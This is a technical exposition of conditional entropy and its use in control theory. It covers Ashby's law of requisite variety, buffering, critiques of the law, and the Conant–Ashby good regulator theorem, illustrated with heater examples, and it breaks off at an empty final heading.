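# Conditional entropy as a measure of regulation and control

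## What does it mean, in bits, for one part of a system to determine another?

Conditional entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures how much uncertainty about one variable remains, on average, for someone who knows the value of another. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. Communication engineers use conditional entropy to describe how much information noise destroys on a line, and cryptographers use it to describe how much a codebreaker still has to find out. It also applies to regulation, which means holding a quantity steady while the conditions around it change. A thermostat, a cell with a constant salt level and a pilot flying level in gusty air succeed largely because what they do depends in the right way on what happens around them, and conditional entropy measures that dependence.

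The idea that controllers gather and use information goes back at least to Norbert Wiener and W. Ross Ashby, who helped found cybernetics in the 1940s and 1950s. Touchette and Lloyd credit them and others with this idea in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, but found few attempts to turn it into a quantitative theory. They propose treating a controller as a kind of communication channel, so that the entropies of communication theory apply directly.

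In a house whose heating has an outdoor sensor, for example, the outside temperature is the environment state, D, which the heating must respond to. Many writers call D the disturbance. The heater's setting is the state of the regulator, R, and the indoor temperature is the outcome, E. D and R together determine E, sometimes along with a chance event such as an open door. Touchette and Lloyd write X, C and X′ for D, R and E.

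### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

Suppose that the outside temperature is 0, 5, 10 or 15 °C, each with probability 1/4. Two yes/no questions are always enough to find out which: first whether it is below 7 °C, then one more question to choose between the remaining two. D therefore carries two bits of uncertainty. The general formula for entropy is

H(D) = −Σ p(d) log₂ p(d)

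where the sum runs over the possible values d and p(d) is the probability of each. The term −log₂ p(d) is large for rare values and small for common ones, so H(D) is the average surprise on learning D. For n equally likely values it comes to log₂ n, the largest figure that n values allow. If the four temperatures instead had probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, H(D) would fall to 1.75 bits, because one could ask about the commonest temperature first and often stop there. Entropy is zero only when D never varies.

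The formula uses only the probabilities. *Information Theory*, a set of lecture notes from Graz University of Technology, points out that relabelling the values leaves the entropy unchanged. This makes the measure very general, but it also means that it does not account for the size of an error. A sensor that cannot tell 0 °C from 5 °C loses as many bits as one that cannot tell 0 °C from 15 °C, although the second fault would make a house much less comfortable.

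Now let someone look at the heater. A particular setting r changes the probabilities of the outside temperatures from p(d) to p(d|r), and these new probabilities have an entropy of their own, H(D|R=r). Conditional entropy is the average of these entropies over all the settings, with each setting weighted by how often it occurs:

H(D|R) = Σ p(r) H(D|R=r) = −Σ p(d,r) log₂ p(d|r)

Mutual information is the reduction that R brings about:

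I(D;R) = H(D) − H(D|R)

I(D;R) is the average of log₂ [p(d,r) / (p(d)p(r))]. This formula treats D and R alike, so I(D;R) also equals H(R) − H(R|D), and the setting gives as much information about the weather as the weather gives about the setting. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when the two variables are statistically independent. Touchette and Lloyd use this to distinguish open-loop from closed-loop control. In open-loop control, I(D;R) = 0 because the regulator's setting doesn't depend on the weather, as with a heater that stays at one setting all winter. Control is closed-loop when the setting does depend on the weather, which makes I(D;R) greater than zero.

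### When one variable is a function of the other

R determines D if D = f(R) for some function f, so that each setting goes with only one outside temperature. This is true if and only if the conditional entropy H(D|R) is 0.

If D is a function of R, every setting leaves a single possible temperature with probability 1. Each H(D|R=r) is then zero, and so is their average, H(D|R). To prove the converse, Cover and Thomas (2007), in *Elements of Information Theory*, suppose that some setting that does occur leaves two temperatures possible. Both then have conditional probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, and −t log₂ t is positive for any such probability t. No other term in the sum is negative, so H(D|R) must be positive. Settings that never occur have no weight in the average.

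A heater with only two settings is on when the outside temperature, D, is 0 or 5 °C and off when it is 10 or 15 °C. Its setting, R, therefore shows only which half of the range D lies in. The heater is on half the time, and each setting leaves two equally likely temperatures, or one bit of uncertainty. So H(D|R) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit, and I(D;R) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The outside temperature completely determines the heater's setting, so H(R|D) = 0.

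Suppose instead that the heater has four settings, one for each outside temperature D, and a fan turned on or off by an unrelated coin toss. Let R be the setting and the fan's state taken together. R has eight equally likely states, so its entropy is three bits. The setting identifies the temperature, so H(D|R) = 0 and I(D;R) = 2 bits. But the temperature does not determine whether the fan runs, so H(R|D) = 1 bit.

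With the two-setting heater, the weather (D) determines what the regulator does (R). With the heater and fan, R determines D, so an observer could tell the weather from what the regulator does. The table adds two simpler cases for comparison, and all figures are in bits.

| Regulator | H(D) | H(R) | Uncertainty about D, given R | Uncertainty about R, given D | I(D;R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two settings, on and off | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
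| Four settings plus random fan | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Four settings, no fan | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Random fan only | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A measure that treats both directions alike can hide the difference. Cover and Thomas show that the sum H(D|R) + H(R|D) behaves like a distance and is zero only when each variable determines the other. By this measure, the on/off heater and the heater with the random fan are both one bit from D, even though the on/off heater's state gives only half the information about the weather and the other heater's state gives all of it.

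The same two heaters show that noise and information loss are separate. Touchette and Lloyd call a system perfectly observable when H(D|R) = 0, and they stress that a sensor can meet this condition while behaving randomly. The random fan, for example, adds a bit of noise but loses no information. They add that a sensor can lose more information than the entropy of its noise, as the on/off heater does when it loses a bit despite having no noise.

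The distinction between the two directions matters because the main theorems on regulation do not all concern the same one. The good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ashby, for instance, concerns H(R|D), which measures whether the regulator's behaviour is a function of its environment. A claim that the regulator contains a full record of its environment would concern H(D|R). The on/off heater's behaviour is a function of its environment, but the heater does not contain a full record of that environment.

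### Equivocation, and a score between 0 and 1

An older name for H(D|R) is "equivocation", which Shannon (1945) defined as a measure of secrecy in a memorandum on secrecy systems. In that setting, D is the original message and R is the text an enemy intercepts, so a cipher designer wants the equivocation to be high. In communication, equivocation is the uncertainty about the sent message that remains after the signal arrives, so it should be low. Touchette and Lloyd adopt the communication reading and treat H(D|R) as the information lost in the regulator's sensor.

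Suppose a sensor shows whether it is cold or warm outside, both equally likely, and is wrong one time in a hundred. The equivocation is 0.081 bits rather than 0.01, because the user does not know which readings are wrong.

Fano's inequality uses the equivocation, H(D|R), to set a lower bound on the error rate when guessing D from R. In the simple form that *Information Theory* derives, a guess is wrong with probability at least (H(D|R) − 1) / log₂ n, where n is the number of values D can take. Suppose the outside temperature has sixteen equally likely values and the heater is still only on or off. Then H(D|R) is 3 bits, so the error rate is at least 50%. The true rate is 87.5%, since each setting leaves eight candidates. The bound is loose here, but it holds for every method of guessing.

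To compare regulators in different environments, it is tempting to divide by the amount there was to know:

score = 1 − H(D|R) / H(D) = I(D;R) / H(D)

Statisticians call this the uncertainty coefficient. It is 0 when R carries no information about D and 1 when R determines D. It has an advantage over counting correct guesses. If frost comes on one night in a hundred, a device that always shows "no frost" is right 99% of the time but has a coefficient of 0, because its reading carries no information about frost.

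However, the score can mislead in several ways. First, it depends on which variable is used to predict the other. The on/off heater scores 0.5 as a guide to the weather, while the weather scores 1 as a guide to the heater. The heater with the fan scores 1 as a guide to the weather, while the weather scores 2/3 as a guide to that heater. Cover and Thomas set the score as an exercise for two variables with the same distribution. Under that condition, the score is the same in both directions and a score of 1 means a one-to-one match, but a regulator and its environment rarely have the same distribution.

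The score also depends on how finely the environment is described. With sixteen outside temperatures instead of four, the on/off heater's score falls from 0.5 to 0.25, although neither the heater nor the house has changed. If the house is so well insulated that only the difference between cold and warm matters, the heater scores poorly even though it makes the only distinction it needs to. Nor does a higher score necessarily mean more bits. A perfect score on the frost question represents only 0.081 bits, while the 0.25 with sixteen temperatures represents one bit, about twelve times as much. When D never varies, the score is undefined because its denominator is zero. It is therefore safer to report the score with the bit values used to calculate it.

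### Four facts about entropy

Most of the theorems on regulation rest on a few properties of these quantities. The first is the chain rule:

H(D,R) = H(R) + H(D|R) = H(D) + H(R|D)

Here H(D,R) is the entropy of the pair. The rule holds because p(d,r) = p(r)p(d|r) and logarithms turn products into sums. For the heater with the fan, the two ways of expanding H(D,R) give 3 + 0 and 2 + 1, both three bits. It follows from the rule that a function of D never has more entropy than D. If R = g(D), then H(R|D) = 0, and the rule reduces to H(D) = H(R) + H(D|R), which is at least H(R).

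Conditioning never raises entropy on average, so H(D|R) ≤ H(D). *Information Theory* proves this from the inequality log₂ t ≤ (t − 1) log₂ e. Substituting t = p(d)p(r)/p(d,r) and averaging over all pairs turns the left side into H(D|R) − H(D). The right side is at most zero because the products p(d)p(r) sum to at most 1.

Observing one variable never increases the uncertainty about another on average, but a single reading can. For example, suppose a frost alarm sounds on two nights in three. There is frost on half of those nights, and never when the alarm is silent. Frost therefore comes on one night in three, so the uncertainty before anyone checks the alarm is 0.918 bits. It rises to 1 bit when the alarm sounds and falls to zero when the alarm is silent. The average over all nights is 0.667 bits, so the alarm carries 0.251 bits of information about frost. This example uses probabilities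 from a worked example in Cover and Thomas.

Entropy is also concave. Mixing two distributions p and q in proportions λ and 1 − λ gives at least the average of their entropies:

H(λp + (1−λ)q) ≥ λH(p) + (1−λ)H(q)

Suppose we choose between p and q by flipping a weighted coin. The right-hand side is the average uncertainty for someone who sees the result, and the left-hand side is the uncertainty for someone who doesn't. By the previous fact, seeing the result cannot increase uncertainty on average.

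Finally, processing cannot create information. Let S be the reading of the outdoor sensor, and suppose that the heater has no access to the weather except through S. Then

I(D;R) ≤ I(D;S)

If R has access to D only through S, R adds nothing about D for someone who already has S. S and R together therefore carry only I(D;S) bits about D, and R alone cannot carry more than that. Better electronics between sensor and heater may make better use of the reading, but they cannot recover what the sensor missed. Cover and Thomas show as a corollary that if everything must pass through a stage with only k states, at most log₂ k bits survive. A wire that is either live or dead can therefore transmit at most one bit about the weather at a time, whatever is connected to either end. If the heater also has an indoor thermometer, it has a second source of information about D, and the limit set by S no longer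 applies.

### Temperatures that vary continuously

Real temperatures vary continuously and are not limited to four values. A temperature given with unlimited precision has infinitely many digits, so its entropy in the sense above is infinite. There are two usual ways to handle this.

One is coarse-graining, which means dividing the scale into cells of width Δ and recording only which cell a value falls in. Touchette and Lloyd do this and describe systems as perfectly controllable to accuracy Δ. All the results above then apply unchanged, but every claim that R determines D is relative to the resolution Δ. For small cells, halving the width adds about one bit to H(D).

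The other way is differential entropy, which replaces the sum by an integral over the probability density f:

h(D) = −∫ f(x) log₂ f(x) dx

Control engineers often prefer differential entropy because it suits noise with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Gupta and Murray's *Lecture Summary* lists it among the basic tools for control over networks and gives a formula for Gaussian variables. For a single variable with standard deviation σ, the formula in bits is h = ½ log₂(2πeσ²). If the outside temperature has a standard deviation of 5 °C, this comes to 4.37 bits. For the same weather in Fahrenheit, the standard deviation is 9 degrees and the result is 5.22 bits. With a standard deviation of 0.1 °C the result is −1.27 bits, and as the standard deviation approaches zero, the result approaches minus infinity instead of zero. So a differential entropy is not an amount of uncertainty in the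 ordinary sense, and a value of zero does not mean that one variable determines another.

A change of units shifts h(D) and h(D|R) by the same amount, so their difference, I(D;R) = h(D) − h(D|R), does not change and keeps its meaning. The normalised score, however, depends on the cell width. With a noisy sensor, I(D;R) usually approaches a finite value as the cells shrink, while H(D) grows without limit, so the score falls towards zero. Anyone who quotes such a score for a continuous variable should also give the cell width.

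### Determination without causation

In the statistical sense used here, one variable "determines" another if the value of the second can be inferred from the value of the first. This does not establish whether either variable acts on the other, or which one does. Two accurate thermometers in the same garden determine each other's readings, but moving the needle of one by hand will not affect the other. A heater on a night-time timer has no sensor, yet its state shares information with the outside temperature because nights are colder. Judged by mutual information alone, the heater would count as sensing the temperature. Finding out what a component causes requires considering what happens when someone intervenes on it, which is what causal measures of control try to measure.

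Conditional entropy can be low even when no regulation is taking place. Touchette and Lloyd warn that the outcome may be perfectly predictable from the controller's state without being stable. Suppose the heater in a draughty house breaks down, so that the indoor temperature follows the outdoor one, while the heater's display still shows the outdoor sensor's reading. If R is the display and E is the indoor temperature, then R determines E and H(E|R) = 0. But the indoor temperature varies as much as the weather does, and H(E) is still two bits. A regulator has to reduce H(E) itself, which requires both information about the conditions and different responses to different conditions.

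## How varied must a regulator's responses be?

A heater with one setting cannot cancel any change in the weather, and one with two settings can cancel only some. Ashby turned this observation into a theorem, the law of requisite variety, in a 1956 textbook. He used "variety" to mean the number of distinct states a variable can take, or the logarithm of that number. The law sets a lower limit on the variety of outcomes, given the variety of the disturbances and of the regulator's responses.

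### A game on a table

Ashby presents regulation as a game between two players, D and R, who can both see a table of letters. D picks a row, then R, who knows the row, picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wins if it is *a*.

| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always win with this table by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ, and could force *b* or *c* just as easily. In the heated house, the row is the outside temperature, the column is the heater's setting and the letter is the indoor temperature. The table stands for the physics of the house, which the regulator cannot change.

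Some tables make the game too easy. If one column had *a* in every row, R could pick it every time without looking at D's move. Ashby therefore starts with tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. If R stays in one column of such a table, every change in D's move changes the outcome. The following table, with six rows and three columns, is of this kind:

| D's move | α | β | γ |
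|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | g | h |
| 2 | g | h | f |
| 3 | h | f | g |
| 4 | s | t | u |
| 5 | t | u | s |
| 6 | w | x | y |

Suppose R forgets about winning and only tries to keep the number of different outcomes small. R must choose one cell in each row. Any given letter appears at most once per column, so R can obtain it in at most three rows. Six rows therefore produce at least 6/3 = 2 different letters. With r rows and c columns, the same argument gives

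number of outcomes ≥ r/c

With two responses R can at best halve the number of outcomes, and with three R can at best cut it to a third. If V is the logarithm of the number of states, the division becomes a subtraction:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Ashby's slogan for this was "only variety can destroy variety".

R may not be able to reach the minimum number of outcomes. In the six-row table, R can get *f* in each of the first three rows and *s* in rows 4 and 5, but the letters in row 6 appear in no other row, so R cannot get fewer than three outcomes. Having enough responses is therefore necessary for success but not sufficient.

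### From counting to entropy

Counting gives a rare storm the same weight as daily drizzle. Ashby's second version of the law uses entropies, which take account of how often each state occurs. It rests on one assumption:

H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R)

In words, someone who knows only the regulator's state is at least as uncertain about the outcome as about the environment. This corresponds to the rule against repeated letters. If the heater's setting is fixed and each outside temperature gives a different indoor temperature, the indoor temperature is as uncertain as the outside temperature. The outcome can be more uncertain than the environment if, for example, someone leaves a door open at random.

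The proof takes four steps.

1. By the chain rule, H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R), since both sides equal H(D,R).
2. By the assumption, putting H(E|R) in place of H(D|R) can only raise the right-hand side, so H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R).
3. By the chain rule again, H(R) + H(E|R) is the joint entropy H(R,E), which is never more than H(R) + H(E).
4. Therefore H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E), which rearranges to

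H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

For a given H(D) and H(R), the limit is lowest when the environment fully determines the regulator's response, so that H(R|D) = 0. The limit is then H(D) − H(R), which has the same form as the counting law.

Suppose D has eight equally likely states, or 3 bits, and R uses four responses equally often, or 2 bits. If D determines R, at least 3 − 2 = 1 bit of uncertainty remains in the outcome. If the response is partly random, with H(R|D) = 0.5 bits, at least 3 + 0.5 − 2 = 1.5 bits remain, because half a bit of the regulator's variety is unrelated to the environment and cannot help cancel it.

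The right-hand side has a simpler form. Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015), in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics*, identify H(R) − H(R|D) as the mutual information between regulator and disturbance. Subtracting I(D;R) from H(D) leaves H(D|R), so the law becomes

H(E) ≥ H(D|R)

The outcome is therefore at least as uncertain as the environment is to someone who knows the regulator's state. In the two numerical cases, H(D|R) is 1 bit and 1.5 bits. This form also shortens the proof to one line, H(E) ≥ H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), because conditioning never raises entropy on average.

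It also shows that the regulator's variety does not matter by itself. A fan that runs at random has 1 bit of variety, but the limit stays at H(D), which is 2 bits, just as it would if the fan never ran. Touchette and Lloyd later derived a related limit on how much a regulator's information can improve on blind control.

When there is no noise and no column repeats an outcome, H(E|R) equals H(D|R), and the exact result is

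H(E) = H(D|R) + I(E;R)

The regulator reaches the limit only if the outcome is independent of the regulator's state. The table compares three ways of using the on/off heater from the earlier example, with its four equally likely outside temperatures. In this comparison, heating raises the indoor temperature a fixed number of degrees above the outdoor temperature.

| Heater | Indoors when it is 0, 5, 10 and 15 °C outside | H(D given R), bits | H(E), bits |
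|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 degrees at 0 and 5 °C | 10, 15, 10, 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds 5 degrees at 0 and 5 °C | 5, 10, 10, 15 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Adds 10 degrees at 10 and 15 °C | 0, 5, 20, 25 | 1 | 2 |

In every case, the heater's state carries one bit of information about the weather, but only the first heater achieves a full bit of regulation. The second is too weak. The third is wired backwards, so there are as many indoor temperatures as outdoor ones, and they are further apart.

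The entropy version is weaker than the counting version in one respect, because it describes averages over many repetitions. Girolami and colleagues point out that Ashby thought this unrealistic for much of living and social behaviour. A flood that comes on one day in a thousand adds only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty, but the first flood may destroy a house that has no defence against it. For single events and events that depend on one another, Girolami and colleagues return to the counting law or suggest other kinds of entropy. They also note that in quantum physics the conditional entropy corresponding to H(R|D) can be negative, which would lower the limit, and they conjecture that a quantum regulator could exploit this.

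### Buffering

Ashby contrasts a tortoise with a fencer. The tortoise's shell reduces all sorts of blows and bites to a negligible disturbance of the tissue inside, without any action by the tortoise. The fencer wears no armour and has to watch the opponent and parry each thrust. In the game, a shell corresponds to a column in which the same outcome appears in many rows, so one response deals with all of them.

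If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, then c columns can produce it in up to kc rows. The number of outcomes is then at least r/(kc), or in logarithms

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where K = log k

For entropies, Ashby relaxes the assumption to H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) − K. The proof runs as before and gives

H(E) ≥ H(D|R) − K

K measures buffering. Suppose that, because of thick walls, outside temperatures of 0 and 5 °C have the same effect indoors, as do 10 and 15 °C. Then k is 2 and K is 1 bit. Knowing whether the heater is on or off leaves one bit of uncertainty about the weather, but the walls keep that difference from affecting the indoor temperature, so the heater can in principle hold it constant.

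For a table without noise, the amount of buffering is exactly H(D|E,R), the uncertainty about the environment that remains when both the outcome and the regulator's state are known. It measures the differences in the environment that change neither the outcome nor the regulator's state. It cannot exceed log k, because at most k rows are compatible with a given outcome and column.

Buffering also spares the body the energy, knowledge and information that active intervention would take, according to *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014), which applies the law to ageing.

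### Shannon's correction channel

Ashby found the law before he saw its connection with the tenth theorem of Shannon's communication theory, as he explains in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1991), a reprint of a 1958 paper. Suppose that noise garbles messages on a line, and an observer who sees both ends sends corrections along a second line. To remove the errors, the second line must carry at least the equivocation of the first, which was 0.081 bits per reading for the cold-or-warm sensor.

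Ashby compares the disturbance to noise and the regulator to the correction line. The message is constant, and so has zero entropy, because the goal is to keep the outcome from changing. A regulator's capacity to remove disturbance therefore cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel.

In one of Ashby's exercises, a ship's bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, a total of (log₂ 9)/5 + log₂ 50, or about 6.3 bits per second. If these controls are normally enough for full regulation, then gusts, traffic and shoals normally require no more than that. In another exercise, an insect faces ten independent dangers, each present or absent in any second, which require at most 10 bits per second. Its optic nerve has a hundred fibres, each carrying 20 bits per second, so it has 2,000 bits per second available.

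Ashby's law matches only part of Shannon's theorem, although *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008), a survey of systems thinking, calls it a restatement. The theorem also guarantees that a correction line with enough capacity can remove almost all the errors, given suitable coding. Ashby's law doesn't guarantee that having more responses will help, because if every cell in a row contains *b*, a regulator with a hundred columns will still get *b*.

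### Requisite knowledge

Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn combine buffering and random responses in one inequality in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of cybernetics:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K

They credit the systems theorist Aulin with extending the law in this way and interpret H(R|D) as ignorance. A regulator needs a range of actions, but it must also "know" which action suits which disturbance. On their reading, H(R|D) = 0 is complete knowledge and H(R|D) = H(R) is complete ignorance. The term already appears in Ashby's entropy proof, so it is mainly the interpretation that is new.

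The interpretation explains why extra options can be useless. If only one action is right, a regulator that picks at random succeeds a quarter of the time with four actions and one time in a hundred with a hundred. Random choice adds as much to H(R|D) as to H(R), so the limit on the outcome does not change.

As a measure of knowledge, however, H(R|D) gives odd results. A heater that never changes its setting has H(R|D) = 0 and also H(R|D) = H(R), so it would count as both completely knowledgeable and completely ignorant. The heater wired backwards has H(R|D) = 0 although it always does the wrong thing. The four-setting heater with a random fan has one bit of "ignorance" although its state identifies the weather perfectly. H(R|D) measures how random the response is, but whether the response is appropriate depends on the table.

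### A theorem or a tautology?

Ashby held that no experiment, new material or electronic circuit could overturn the law, because it concerns the possible arrangements of a rectangular table, and experiments can only supply the tables. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objects that it is a "limited tautology" and not a generally applicable law. Dewhurst argues that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and may miss options when they design controllers.

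Ashby and Dewhurst agree that the law is not an empirical discovery. The dispute is over how often its condition holds in practice. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom wherever it starts, so its resting place stays the same without a regulator even when its starting position varies. This contradicts the simple form of the law, H(E) ≥ H(D|R), but not the form with K. However, a large enough K can make the law fit any counterexample. The inequality is predictive only when there is an independent reason to think that K is small, and Dewhurst's charge has force on this point.

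A common way of counting disturbances raises the same difficulty. *What is a Systems Approach?* counts two disturbances as distinct only if they need different responses, and concedes that this convention "does a lot of the work". Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, also adopt it, defining the environment as the set of states that require distinct behaviour. Successful regulation then requires H(D|R) = 0, which implies H(R) ≥ H(D). This convention brings the law close to being true by definition, because a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are situations that need different responses.

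Ashby admitted that simple cases hardly need a law. A photographer whose twenty subjects need different exposures and distances obviously needs a camera with at least twenty settings. He thought the law would be useful in very large systems, where intuition gives no answer. Finding out which situations need different responses still takes observation.

### Large responses to many small differences

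Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam (2014) object in *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* that Ashby's law does not account for scale. A person can ignore a falling raindrop but not a falling rock, even if both take the same number of bits to describe. Air molecules constantly strike the skin, but people need to respond only to their collective effects, such as a high wind. A large response can also be based on a coarse description. For example, someone who goes indoors during a storm does not need to know the path of each raindrop.

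Allen and colleagues describe Ashby's examples as requiring a unique reaction to every action of the environment. That is true of his tables without repeated outcomes, but not of his tortoise, whose shell protects it from a raindrop without a unique reaction. Their objection is stronger against entropy as a measure, because entropy treats any two states as equally different and so gives no way to predict which differences a body or a wall will absorb.

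One of Ashby's own applications shows the problem. He argued that Hitler's power of regulation over Germany was no more than one man-power, and left the claim to be tested later. This figure limits the number of separate decisions one person can make, but it is a poor guide to how much one decision can change. A single order that millions obey can produce the same behaviour in very different circumstances, which in the game corresponds to a column full of repeated outcomes.

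Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam build scale into the law by dividing the system and the environment into components. Suppose two rooms each need heat half the time, independently of each other, and each has its own thermostat. Together the thermostats need two bits of variety, but they must also be connected to the right rooms. If the wires are crossed, the thermostats' combined state still matches the rooms' combined needs, but each room gets the heat that the other needs. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam therefore require each component of the system to match its own part of the environment.

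Now suppose that both rooms always need heat at the same time. The environment has only one bit of variety, but that bit involves both rooms. Two thermostats that switch independently have two bits, which is more than enough by Ashby's count, but one will often be on while the other is off. The multiscale version of the law requires a system to have at least as much complexity as its environment at every scale. The thermostats fail this requirement because they have no complexity at the scale of two rooms, where the environment has one bit.

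Coordination makes a system's parts less independent, so the system gains variety at larger scales by giving up variety at smaller ones. Two thermostats that always switch together have one bit at the larger scale but can no longer treat the rooms differently. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam give the example of ants, which may have more fine-grained complexity than their environment but can move a large object only by coordinating. *Special Operations Forces* (2016) likewise argues that good control in a complex environment depends on both variety and scale. The multiscale law is still a necessary but not sufficient condition for a system to match its environment.

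### Does a regulator need as many states as its environment?

Many writers cite the law as if it required this. *Requisite Variety and the Difference that Makes a Difference*, an introduction to a reprint of Ashby's work, says that many references to the law distort it or have little connection with what he wrote. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) says that the regulator must match the number of states in the system. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), on AI agents, says that a regulator with a smaller state space than its environment cannot neutralise all disturbances. It also gives a limit close to Ashby's, in which the entropy of the output is at least the entropy of the environment minus the channel capacity.

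One of Ashby's exercises is a counterexample. A butler expects one of three guests and has whisky, gin and sherry. Mr A drinks sherry or wine, Mrs B drinks gin or brandy, and Mr C drinks red wine, brandy or sherry. The butler needs only two responses to suit any of the three guests, gin for Mrs B and sherry for either of the men.

The requirement also falls if more than one outcome is acceptable. If there are r environment states, each outcome appears at most k times in a column, and m outcomes are acceptable, a regulator needs at least r/(km) responses. Suppose there are sixteen outside temperatures, the walls merge them in pairs, and any of four indoor temperatures will do. The minimum is then 16/(2 × 4) = 2 settings, and an on/off heater of the right strength is enough.

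In *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Principia Cybernetica Web), Heylighen and Joslyn reject the stronger claim for a similar reason: it ignores buffering. Their example is a bacterium that copes with a complex environment using only two actions, raising or lowering its rate of random movement. This example is less clear than the butler example because the bacterium acts repeatedly. Ten successive choices between two actions allow 1,024 different sequences, so its variety over time is much greater than one bit.

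A regulator with enough variety can still fail. *What is a Systems Approach?* prints the inequality the wrong way round, as V(E) ≤ V(D) − V(R), and wrongly infers that a regulator with more variety than the disturbances counters them perfectly. For example, a heater with four settings has as much variety as four outside temperatures. But if it adds 0, 5, 10 and 15 degrees when it is 0, 5, 10 and 15 °C outside, the rooms will be at 0, 10, 20 and 30 °C.

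## Must the best regulator be a function of what it regulates?

Ashby's law puts a lower limit on the outcome's entropy, and that limit is lowest when the environment fully determines the regulator's response (H(R|D) = 0). This suggests that the best regulator is a function of its environment, but it does not prove it, because even the best regulator may not reach the limit. Conant and Ashby (1970) proved it in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, and the result is now known as the good regulator theorem. The mathematics is short and correct, and critics object mainly to the claim that the theorem shows anything about models.

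### What the theorem states

Conant and Ashby give one example of a hunter firing at a pheasant. The bird's path, the wind and the light differ from shot to shot, and the hunter's brain has to produce movements that suit them. Conant and Ashby write R for the regulator, S for the state of the rest of the system and Z for the outcome. Their S is D in this report, and their Z is E. They use another letter for the more distant causes that disturb S, such as a gust of wind, but the proof does not use them.

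The theorem takes as given p(D), which is how often each state of the environment occurs, and a table like Ashby's, which gives a single outcome for each pair of state and response. A regulator is a set of conditional probabilities p(R|D), which specify how often it makes each response in each state. A deterministic regulator always makes the same response to a given state, while a random one may vary its response.

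Conant and Ashby considered three definitions of success. The outcome might have to belong to a set of good outcomes, its typical deviation on a numerical scale might have to be small, or its entropy might have to be small. They chose entropy because it also applies to outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawler's catch. An optimal regulator is therefore one that makes H(E) as small as the table and p(D) allow. The theorem is then:

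The simplest optimal regulator is a mapping from D to R. That is, R = h(D) for some function h, and H(R|D) = 0.

"Simplest" means free of randomness that doesn't affect the outcome. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani expresses this condition in bits, with the simplest optimal regulator being the one with the smallest H(R|D).

Unlike the simple form of Ashby's law, the theorem allows the same outcome to appear many times in a column, so it covers passive defences, such as a tortoise's shell, as well as active ones, such as a fencer's parries. But it doesn't specify how small H(E) can be.

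### Four ways to run a heater

Suppose it is 0 °C outside half the time, 5 °C a quarter of the time and 10 °C a quarter of the time, so H(D) is 1.5 bits. The heater adds 10, 15 or 20 degrees, and on its low setting it can also run a fan that doesn't affect the temperature. The table gives the indoor temperature in °C.

| Outside | Low | Low with fan | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
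| 5 °C | 15 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 °C | 20 | 20 | 25 | 30 |

Only 20 °C appears in every row, so H(E) can be zero only if the house is always at 20 °C. The next table compares four regulators, two of which toss a coin in one kind of weather.

| Regulator | At 0, 5 and 10 °C outside | H(R given D), bits | I(D;R), bits | H(E), bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random heat | high or medium; medium; low | 0.5 | 1 | 0.811 |
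| Random fan | high; medium; low, with or without fan | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Deterministic | high; medium; low | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Constant | medium; medium; medium | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The random-heat regulator leaves the house at 15 °C a quarter of the time. The random-fan regulator is optimal but not the simplest, because its coin toss is unnecessary. The deterministic regulator is both optimal and simplest. The constant regulator also has H(R|D) = 0, but it is the worst of the four.

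### The proof

Conant and Ashby first prove a lemma: an optimal regulator never produces two different outcomes in the same state.

Suppose that it did. In some state d, it sometimes makes response r₁, which leads to outcome e₁, and sometimes r₂, which leads to a different outcome e₂. Let e₁ be at least as likely overall as e₂. Now alter the regulator so that, in state d, it makes response r₁ a little more often and r₂ a little less often. A small probability Δ moves from e₂ to e₁, and nothing else changes. As Δ grows, H(E) changes at the rate

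log₂ [(p(e₂) − Δ) / (p(e₁) + Δ)]

This is negative because the fraction is less than 1. The altered regulator therefore has a lower H(E) than the original, so the original was not optimal. Hence every optimal regulator makes the outcome a function of the environment, which means H(E|D) = 0.

The second step removes unnecessary randomness. An optimal regulator may use several responses in one state, but by the lemma they all lead to the same outcome, so we can keep one and drop the others without changing any outcome. Doing this in every state leaves exactly one response per state, which makes the regulator a mapping from D to R.

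In the example, the random-heat regulator doesn't satisfy the lemma's condition, because when it is 0 °C outside, the indoor temperature is sometimes 15 °C and sometimes 20 °C. The random-fan regulator does satisfy it, and the second step turns that regulator into the deterministic one.

### A shorter argument

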